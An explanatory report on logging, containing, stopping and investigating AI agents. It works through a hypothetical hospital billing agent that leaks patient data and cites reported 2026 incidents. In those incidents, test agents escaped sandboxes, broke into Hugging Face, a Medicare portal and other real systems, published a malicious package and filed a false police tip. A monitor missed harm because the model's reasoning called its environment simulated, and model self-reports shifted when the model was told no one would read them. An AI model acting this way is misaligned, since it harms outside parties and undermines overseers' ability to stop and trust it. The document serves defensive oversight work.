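At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, anchoring every 100 entries would cost the hospital about $13,800 a day on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or about $4.60 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The hospital could afford the cheaper network but would gain little from it, because it already has a contract with the insurer in which they could name a timestamp authority and a custodian. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense for organisations that have no contract and can't agree on a custodian.

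### Entries that were false or missing from the start

All these defences protect whatever reaches the log, even if it is false. A hash chain therefore passed the 28 coding-agent logs that Dai and colleagues had falsified at the source. Zhao reports that a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

Zhao proves that an agent's own records can't confirm a claim about all of its actions. The proof applies even if the records have signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints, because omitting an action changes none of these. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a signed and chained log contains three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway's log contains four. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify its log's completeness without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of entries that were added to the log.

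An attacker who takes over the hospital's gateway can likewise write false entries with valid hashes and signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their system protects only entries made before such a takeover. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass or replace, but they have not built such a setup.

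### The four integrity levels

Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0, none:** someone can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed:** a third party can verify entries, or batches of them, without relying on the original system.

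The scale is a useful shorthand for comparing products, but a higher level is not always safer. A hospital administrator who could rewrite a Level 2 chain might be unable to alter Level 1 append-only storage run by another company. Level 3 doesn't require anyone outside the hospital to hold a root, so a hospital that holds its own signing key could delete the newest entries and the log would still verify. A buyer should also ask who runs the storage, who can use the signing key and who holds the roots.

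### What the protection costs

Recent systems add little delay compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

| Source | What the time covers | Median time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Creating an entry with a hash chain, Merkle trees and signed roots | 0.048 ms, against 0.020 ms for plain logging | 512 bytes per entry, against 272 |
| Zhang | Checking permission, saving the entry and updating the tree | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | 448 bytes for a proof from 10,000 entries |
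| *Notarized Agents* | Creating a receipt at the receiving service | 0.45 ms | 467 bytes per receipt |
| Nian and colleagues | The whole Aegis check, including a signed and chained entry | 8.3 ms | – |

For the hospital, the first system would add about 65 seconds of processing and 48 megabytes a day compared with plain logging. About one entry in a hundred would account for most of that time, each taking around 30 milliseconds because the recorder is closing a batch and signing its root. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic data and checked the overhead on only 38 real events.

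Saving entries safely takes longer than hashing them. Shaw cites a prototype that handled 27,193 requests a second when it held records in a buffer, but only about 242 when it forced each record to disk.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder for agents on personal computers. PunkGo would not suit the hospital as it stands, although it handles about 400 actions a second, far more than the hospital's average. It must load every hash in the log to produce a proof, which made a test impractical at 100,000 entries, half the hospital's daily total. It doesn't defend against someone with full administrator rights on the machine. It also keeps no entry for actions it rejects as outside an agent's permissions, so an investigator couldn't find the blocked attempts that came before a successful one. For actions that run a program, PunkGo records what the agent reports and doesn't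 check whether it happened.

### Erasing personal data from a log nobody can alter

Some privacy laws require organisations to erase personal data on request, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The hospital can avoid this conflict by keeping personal data out of the chain.

The log entry for the billing email already refers to a stored copy of the text and its hash. Because billing summaries follow a pattern, a plain hash of one is open to the same guessing as a hashed patient number. A keyed hash, calculated from the text and a secret key together, prevents this. The procedure has four steps:

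1. The gateway creates a random key for the email and saves it in a key store, away from the log.
2. It encrypts the text with another random key and puts it in the content store.
3. It calculates the keyed hash of the text and writes only that hash in the log entry.
4. When the hospital has to erase the text, it deletes the stored copy and destroys both keys.

The log entry does not change, so the chain and the outside roots still pass verification. Nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash, and any backup copies of the encrypted text are unreadable.

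This works only if every copy of the keys is destroyed, including backups. Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's encryption key from a batch key, so anyone with the batch key could recreate a deleted entry key. Destroying the batch key would also make the other entries in the batch unreadable, unless the hospital first re-encrypted them under new keys. Random keys avoid this problem and take little space. Two 32-byte keys for each of 200,000 calls would total about 13 megabytes a day.

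Destroying the keys also destroys evidence. If the insurer later produced a copy of the email, the hospital could no longer use the log to show whether the copy was genuine. The hospital should therefore keep the keys while a complaint is open, if the law allows.

The fields that remain after the key is destroyed may still identify the patient. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether key destruction satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily the remaining data can be linked to a person. Zhang also proposes key destruction but has not yet implemented it.

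The technique also can't remove personal data that has already entered the chain. If a clerk types a patient's name into a free-text field and the gateway copies it into the log entry, the hospital can't delete the name without changing that entry's hash. This is another reason to keep free text in the content store and allow only fixed codes and numbers in the log entry.

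## Limiting what an agent can reach, and stopping it

A well-protected log would show that the billing agent read a second patient's record, but it would not have stopped the agent from reading it. Containment controls are meant to do that. Some limit an agent before it starts, some slow or pause it while it runs, and others stop it after an alarm.

### Limits set before the agent starts

**Purpose binding** begins with a written purpose. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each agent's owner, business purpose, permitted tools and risk class before issuing any credentials. The billing agent's purpose might be "send an insurer a summary of the treatment behind one claim". Software can't enforce that sentence, so the hospital has to turn it into values a program can compare. When the clerk opens the task, the claims system could give the gateway the claim number, the patient number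 and the insurer's address. The gateway would let the agent read that patient's records, email that insurer and use three named tools for the next ten minutes.

These limits don't control what the agent does with the data it is allowed to read. It could still send the insurer a psychiatric history that the claim didn't require. The limits can also go out of date. If a supplier changes what one of the three tools does, the agent can do more even though nobody has changed its code. Surapani and colleagues therefore want such changes to require a new approval.

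**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. Agents often get more by default. An agent running on a laptop, for example, typically inherits its user's network access, files and credentials (Ableidinger, 2026, *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*). *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which agents hold no standing credentials to make changes. A separate broker makes each change after checking that the agent has authority for it, and refuses if it can't determine whether that authority has been revoked.

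Sub-agents need limits too. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a sub-agent only the permissions that both the administrator's policy and its parent's task allow. The hospital's record-search agent may be able to read any patient's record when a doctor asks, but only one patient's record when the request comes from the billing agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, because that authority may have changed since the task began.

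**Network isolation** restricts which systems an agent can connect to. A firewall could limit the billing agent to the gateway and the company hosting its model. That wouldn't have stopped the billing email, which went through the hospital's own mail server. **Sandboxing** runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine or container, so that a faulty script can't read or delete other files on the same computer. Sandboxing doesn't limit what the agent does through its permitted tools, since the patient database and the mail server are outside the sandbox.

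Isolation can fail, so it needs a second layer. In its August 2026 technical report on a failure of this kind, OpenAI describes putting one set of network controls around each high-risk sandbox and an independent set around the group of machines that runs it. The hospital could combine the sandbox's network rules with a firewall that the agent platform can't reconfigure.

### Limits that act while the agent runs

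A rate limit caps how often an agent can act. The billing agent makes about 20 calls a minute when it is busy, so a cap of 40 would interrupt a runaway loop but rarely affect normal work. Riskier tools need lower caps. If a faulty update made the agent include an extra patient in every summary, a limit of 30 outside emails an hour would restrict the harm to 30 breaches an hour, but it would not prevent the first one.

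A spending limit stops the agent when its model charges reach a set amount. Money is a poor measure of harm, because an email about two patients costs about the same as an email about one. Both kinds of limit are more useful when an agent makes one wrong decision and then takes further actions based on it, a pattern the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

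The hospital can require a person to approve irreversible acts. Its agents send roughly 4,000 messages a day, and approving them all at 30 seconds each would take 33 hours of staff time. Staff working at that pace would probably approve almost everything. The hospital would do better to ask for approval only when something is unusual, such as when an agent working on one claim has read two patients' records, and to show the reviewer both patient numbers.

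An approval step can also let other actions through while it waits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held the branch that had asked for approval but not other actions in the same step. Suppose the billing agent asks to email the insurer and, in the same step, marks the claim as "summary sent". If the clerk then rejects the email, the claim will already be marked as sent.

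Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead during it, and none of the 694 later actions did. How often this happens in practice is less clear. GPT-4o proposed a sensitive action together with another action in 14 per cent of runs, but Khan had written the tasks to make this possible. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that holds all of a run's actions until the person decides. The gate adds about a millisecond to each change and works only if every action passes through it.

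### What a "kill switch" can mean

An organisation that reports having a kill switch may mean any of several acts, each of which leaves something running.

| Act | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | New decisions by that agent | Sub-agents, queued jobs, and use of its tokens by other software |
| Cancel the task | Further steps, if the receiving software cooperates | Calls already under way |
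| Revoke the renewal token | The issue of new access tokens | Use of the current access token until it expires |
| Block the agent at the gateway | Later calls through the gateway | Calls that bypass it, and jobs that other systems have accepted |
| Remove the agent's identity | New logins under that identity | Tokens already issued, where services don't check for changes |

Even several of these acts together may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the process has exited. But another system has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker there can still carry it out. If the hospital's billing agent had scheduled an email for 18:00 and someone ended its process at 15:00, the mail server would still send the email unless someone also cleared the queue.

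A cancellation is often only a request to stop. According to Zhan and colleagues' comparison of agent software, a system that receives a cancellation through the Model Context Protocol may ignore it. In all six frameworks Khan tested, at least one kind of tool call could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should invalidate every credential derived from it. This would work well for sub-agents that serve only the billing agent, but if it disabled the shared record-search agent, it would also interrupt the clinical staff who use it. Zhu and Wang would retire only the billing agent's authority and let the shared agent continue with work that someone else had independently authorised. They also recommend reporting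 a stop as "indeterminate" when a system can't confirm that it has no work left, so that nobody takes the lack of a response as proof that the stop succeeded.

Open approval requests are easy to overlook when stopping an agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tests whether a stop withdraws them. If it doesn't, a clerk could approve an email from an agent the hospital had already stopped. In the same tests, one program stopped correctly but then crashed and skipped its end-of-session routines. A hospital that relied on such a routine to save log entries would lose those entries.

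The hospital should therefore block the billing agent at the gateway first, because that is fast and easy to undo. Next it should hold queued jobs, revoke tokens and stop any sub-agents. It can end the process last, once someone has saved a list of what the agent had started. If the agent is compromised or being retired, the hospital should also remove its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent with a revoked session may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other organisations.

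### How many calls get through

The number of calls an agent can make after someone acts is:

further calls = calls per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

A renewal token, usually called a refresh token, lets software obtain new access tokens without logging in again. The agent presents the access token to the database. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revoking renewal tokens but only recommends support for revoking access tokens. Many access tokens are self-contained, so the database can check one without contacting the system that issued it. The database then cannot detect a revocation unless the hospital adds a way to do so.

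Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. If the hospital revoked the billing agent's renewal token just after the agent got a new access token, the agent could make up to 1,200 more calls before that token expired.

| Stop | Delay | Further calls at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the gateway | 5 seconds | 1 or 2 |
| Revoke the renewal token; access tokens last 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 100 |
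| Send an early-revocation signal to the service | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 300 |
| Revoke the renewal token; access tokens last 60 minutes | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 1,200 |
| Wait for a 12-hour credential to expire | Up to 12 hours | Up to 14,400 |

Five seconds is a reasonable assumption. In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, 99 per cent of stop commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or less.

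The 15-minute figure comes from Microsoft's system for telling services to reject a token before it expires. The signal usually arrives much faster, but the system works only with services and software that support it. Because these services can reject a token early, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours. If the signal never arrived, the billing agent could make 33,600 calls in that time. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes using the system for application identities, the kind an agent would normally have, but the hospital's patient database would still need to support it.

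The 12-hour figure is the default for some temporary credentials on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how an administrator can end access sooner by rejecting every credential issued before a chosen time, although the change may take a few minutes. Any other agents using the same role would then have to obtain new credentials.

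Short-lived tokens are the simplest improvement when an agent has to hold its own token. Microsoft found that shorter lifetimes made its applications less reliable without removing the risk, but those findings came from people using office software. If the hospital's 40 agents each renewed one token every five minutes, they would make only 480 renewal requests an hour. When the gateway holds the credential, the agent has no token to misuse, so the block is enough.

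All these delays start when someone acts. If staff spend 30 minutes deciding whether to stop the billing agent, it makes 600 calls before the fastest block can begin.

### What a stop can break

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can leave inconsistent records. If someone stops the billing agent after it has submitted a claim to the insurer but before it has recorded this in the hospital's accounts, a clerk may submit the claim again. For a minor fault, the gateway could refuse new tasks and let the agent finish the current one. If the agent is sending patients' data to the wrong people, the hospital should stop it immediately and correct the accounts by hand.

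The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that halts them "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that such requirements rarely specify what a safe state is, so the hospital needs to define one for each agent. For the billing agent, it could be a list of unfinished claims that a clerk can complete. For the agent that looks up drug doses, a safe state requires a working alternative, such as a printed reference or a pharmacist on call.

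A shutdown that is too broad can do more harm than the original fault. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The hospital's shared service account creates a similar problem, because disabling it would stop several billing agents when only one was at fault.

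A stop can also be too narrow. Zhan and colleagues showed this with a smart-home system in which an assistant read a faulty schedule. When they blocked only the schedule's source after the assistant had read it, the assistant still sent 13 wrong commands to a lamp. Stopping the assistant and its team prevented these commands but ended the assistant's service to users. Blocking all devices also stopped an unrelated program that was working correctly. Their own system traced which agents had used the faulty data and blocked only the resulting commands, so no wrong commands reached the lamp and the unrelated program kept running.

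This method is promising for a hospital where agents share data, but it depends on fast, complete records. In a test with 63 agents, the records reached the central controller tens of seconds late, and the system prevented every later faulty action in only 1 of 22 runs. Most of the successful tests used seven agents or fewer, so they don't show that the method would work with the hospital's 40.

Some effects, such as the disclosure in the billing email, can't be fully reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier saved state may repeat an irreversible act, because it may write a slightly different request that other systems treat as new. The gateway should therefore identify each outgoing email by its task and step, so it can refuse a second copy even if the wording has changed.

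### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report shows that its staff had already noticed related behaviour several times.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and using the internet without permission | No stop reported |
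| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the shared server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source |
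| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* went further by reporting that the company knew in late May. The report supports the narrower claim that one internal team had observed the behaviour. Responders had also traced the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still not aware of it on 5 and 6 July. Although the alert worked, the information didn't reach the people who could have judged how serious it was.

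OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's decision in June. The staff may have thought that scanning a network was normal for agents taking a hacking test. Whatever their reason, the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

OpenAI stopped the agents in stages in July. The first action to end the tests came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July, long enough for 6,680 calls at the billing agent's speed. During this time the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI blocked new runs of the test and cut off outside network access for that part of its research systems. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but an organisation can stop only the agents it knows it has, and staff later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

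OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and tools to stop all work of a given type at once.

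The most important change is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if so, an earlier alert would not have been enough under the old rules, because staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

Thirty minutes would be too long for the billing agent, which could make 600 calls in that time. The hospital can tolerate pausing it first and investigating afterwards.

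### Who should be able to stop an agent

The hospital has little legal guidance for assigning this authority. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may restart.

The clerk should be able to stop her own task, since she is likely to be the first to notice a wrong summary. The security officer on duty should be able to block any single agent without asking a manager. Stopping all 40 agents could affect patients, so a named senior manager and a senior clinician should make that decision, with deputies who can act at night. If an agent is plainly causing serious harm and neither can be reached, the security officer should be able to act alone.

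People who are allowed to stop something may still not do it. Perez describes a man who was trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The hospital should therefore make one person on each shift responsible for responding to alarms, and should not punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

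The system should pause an agent without waiting for a person when the trigger is clear and a pause is safe. For the billing agent, two patient numbers in a one-patient task or a call rate above the limit would qualify. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware can isolate an escaping agent within milliseconds, but speed helps only if the trigger is reliable. If false alarms were as frequent as in the Aegis test, pausing the whole agent each time would interrupt the hospital's agents more than 2,000 times a day. For a weak signal, the gateway should hold only the suspicious call and ask a person, then pause the agent if nobody answers within a few minutes.

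A pharmacist or senior nurse should normally decide whether to pause the agent that looks up drug doses. The exception is when the doses themselves are wrong, because continuing is then more dangerous than stopping.

Restarting an agent requires a separate decision. OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that someone had taken control of its server, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board. At the hospital, the person who approves a restart should not be under pressure to clear the billing backlog, and should see evidence that the fault is gone before approving it.

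## Reconstructing what an agent did after an incident

Before the hospital restarts the billing agent, it needs to know what the agent did and why. The insurer complained about one email, but the same fault may have produced others. Some of the evidence will expire soon, so the order of the work matters.

### The procedure in order

1. Preserve the evidence. The hospital suspends automatic deletion in the agent platform, gateway, database and mail server, and copies the relevant entries to storage that the agent's operators can't change. It also asks the company hosting the model to keep its copies, which may expire sooner. The investigator needs the model version, instructions and tool descriptions from that day, before an engineer corrects them.
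2. Fix the time window. It should start at the last change that could have introduced the fault, even if the first known harm came weeks later, and end when someone blocked the agent. The investigator converts every timestamp to one time zone and measures how far the systems' clocks differ.
3. Find every affected run. The investigator lists all the agent's runs in the window and searches them for the fault, not just for the patient in the complaint.
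4. Join the agent, gateway and database records for each affected run, using shared entry numbers where they exist.
5. Build a timeline. Each line should identify the log it came from, and the investigator should mark any line that is an inference.
6. Decide which rules the agent broke, and which ones the record can't settle.
7. Assign responsibility to the people and components that contributed, including whoever wrote the policy.
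8. Notify the people affected. This comes last because it draws on all the other steps, but a first notice should go out as soon as the hospital knows whose data it disclosed and to whom.

The third step matters even when one run is already well understood. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. It did so in 9 of 43 runs, so an investigator who stopped at the most striking run would have missed the other eight.

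### The billing email with complete records

If the gateway saved the full log entry for the email, with links to the search, the database query and the mail server's message, the investigator can start from the email and follow the links backwards.

| Time by the gateway's clock | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:31 | Clerk C-117 opens task T-48213 for a claim about patient P-1047 | Claims system |
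| 14:05:58 | The billing agent searches by surname and admission date | Gateway entry G-7731866 |
| 14:05:58 | The database returns P-1047 and P-2291 | Database query Q-55120873, which the database timed at 14:06:01 |
| 14:06:12 | The gateway allows an email to the insurer | Gateway entry G-7731904 |
| 14:06:13 | The mail server accepts the email | Mail message M-20418 |
| 10:20 the next day | The insurer reports a second patient's details | Note of the call |

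The database's clock is three seconds ahead, so its own timestamp would put the result three seconds too late. The stored copy of the email contains P-2291's treatment dates, which confirms the disclosure.

Next the investigator looks for other cases. Version 5.2 of the billing agent went live 21 days earlier and has since sent 600 outside emails a day, or 12,600 in all. The gateway recorded which patients' records each task touched, so a query can find every task meant for one patient that touched the records of two or more. Suppose it finds 90. Someone spends seven and a half hours reading those 90 emails, at five minutes each, and finds that 34 of them disclosed another patient's information. In the other 56, the agent retrieved a second patient's record but left it out of the summary.

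The query would miss a disclosure that came from a note misfiled in the right patient's record. To check for this, the investigator could read 300 of the remaining 12,510 emails, chosen at random. Even if all 300 were clean, about 1 per cent of the rest, or around 125 emails, could still be affected. The hospital should tell its regulator that it found 34 cases, not that there were only 34.

The agent complied with version 14 of the outgoing email policy, because the recipient was an approved insurer, but it broke the hospital's privacy policy and went beyond its own written purpose. The clerk made a proper request. The agent chose a poor search, perhaps because a tool description was unclear, and the people who wrote version 14 had the gateway check only the address. The hospital is answerable to the second patient for all of it, but it needs to know what each party did to decide what to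 fix.

### The same email with an unlinked database log

Suppose the gateway saved the search terms but not the results, and the database logged only a time, a shared account and the number of records returned. Investigators could then match the two logs only by time.

If the clocks differ by up to five seconds, about 23 calls could match. Suppose 14 of those reached the database, and three of those 14 returned two records each. Any of the three could be the billing agent's search, and none identifies a patient.

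The investigator still has the text of the email, which contains details of two people. Repeating the search would probably return P-1047 and P-2291, and P-2291's record would match the email. That would be good evidence, but the search would run on today's data, and someone may have corrected an admission date since the email was sent. Searching a backup from the day of the email would give better evidence.

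Even then, the investigator can't rule out that the original search returned one record with a misfiled note in it. In that case, the hospital would need to fix its filing rather than the agent's search.

| Rule | Complete records | Unlinked database log |
|---|---|---|
| Outside emails go only to approved recipients | Kept | Kept |
| A summary contains only the claim's patient | Broken | Broken, as the email's text proves |
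| The agent reads only the record on the claim | Broken | Undecidable from the record, though probably broken |

Finding the other patients takes more work. Without patient numbers, the hospital can't use a query to narrow 12,600 emails down to 90. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 1,050 hours, about six months of full-time work for one person. The hospital could use a language model to pick out emails that seem to describe two people, but the model would miss some. The hospital could also repeat every search, but that would mean opening thousands of patients' records again.

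### Anthropic's search for affected runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind into the company's own models. The review began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Anthropic looked for security tests in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

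Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, four runs of the same test took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

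A search can find incidents only in the runs it covers, and Anthropic's search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to do the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

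The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model accidentally disabled its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test setup prevented this. It then broke into an outside system, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The run ended when its computing budget ran out.

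The hospital should therefore build its list of runs from two independent sources. One can be the agent platform, and the other can be the model company's invoice, which counts requests from every platform. If the company billed for 50,000 more requests than the hospital's logs contain, some runs are missing from the logs, and the hospital should find them before it starts searching.

Routine checks had not caught the incidents earlier because they covered too little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Three of the four incidents each occurred in a single run. If a company reviews one transcript in twenty, it has a 5 per cent chance of reviewing any particular run.

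### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to security and the logs of sub-agents. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about one in 52. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to review them at a minute each.

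The first stage has to keep anything that might be relevant, because nobody reads what it discards. The hospital used a query for one-patient tasks that contained two patient numbers. This query is easy to run and catches the known fault, but the investigator had to add a random sample to look for other faults.

Anthropic reports that the wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a sensible test, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

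The phrase "similar or worse severity" did not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic described some a month later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper covers models that exploited software flaws, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data. The hospital needs a lower severity threshold, because it may have to notify a patient about a disclosure that an engineer would call minor.

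A language model used for the second stage can be misled by the agent's own reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the malicious package. The model had written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The monitors caught the other incidents in the test. A safer design would have one reviewer read only the agent's actions and their results, and a second read everything, including its reasoning. Any disagreement between them would go to a person.

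### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how closely the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. Considerable evidence supported this view, since Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and their written reasoning often referred to a simulation.

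By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that explanation. It had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic restarted the run that produced the malicious package from various points and edited the evidence in front of the model. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did little to change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have had more effect.

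In a separate test, fresh copies of the same model that read each result from the run without the preceding context were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The model's later answers about the incident were also unreliable, since it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would read the answer.

The same method weakened a more encouraging finding Anthropic had pointed out in July, that its newest model stopped its attack after realising the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model kept attacking in most repetitions, so the original outcome may have been luck.

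These experiments don't reveal what a model actually believed, if that question has a clear answer. The fourth incident shows how difficult it is. SecurityWeek reports that 87 per cent of that model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1 per cent raised the possibility of an unrelated victim. When it was questioned afterwards, the model's answers consistently described it as having thought its actions were authorised, but they are still the model's own account.

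The hospital can use the method on a small scale. Suppose the billing agent wrote in its reasoning that it searched by surname because the claim had no patient number. An engineer could rerun that step twenty times on a test copy of the database, with the patient number prominently displayed. If the agent still searches by surname, the missing number wasn't the cause, and the engineer would change the tool description next. The rerun requires the model version, instructions and tool descriptions saved in the first step of the procedure. The engineer must also disconnect the email tool, or the reruns could cause more breaches.

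Anthropic corrected its explanation of why the models acted, but its account of which systems they had entered remained largely unchanged. An investigator's report should keep what an agent did separate from why it did it, and should say "the agent's reasoning stated that both records belonged to the claimant", not "the agent thought so".

### How long the people affected waited

Delay has two parts, the time before an organisation discovers what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell anyone.

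In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes both sides, reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description. Philadelphia police dated the tip to 18 July and said it had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

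Anthropic published its post on 9 October, 83 days after the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police complained of a two-month delay. Anthropic had notified the agencies involved before publishing, so it probably told the police in September.

The case also shows that checking an agent's actions against its rules may not explain the harm. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A program checking those instructions one by one might well have found no violation. The billing email also complied with the gateway's policy. When an agent causes harm without breaking a rule, the investigator should record the missing rule as a finding.

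The Medicare case has a more precise timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out using emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. At around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June, it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records.

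OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it 35 and a half hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

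The delay between the breach and the email was just under 83 days. News reports gave it as 84 because they used the date of the breach in universal time, 18 June, and the date of the email in Australian time. The error is harmless here, but a one-day error at the hospital could put a run outside the search window.

| Incident | From action to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days, though one organisation was still hard to reach |
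| Anthropic's fourth incident | At least six months | Less than six weeks |
| False police tip | About two months for both stages together, according to police | – |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

Discovery took longer than notification in every case where the two can be separated. A daily check for tasks that involved too many patients would therefore save the hospital more time than writing notification letters faster.

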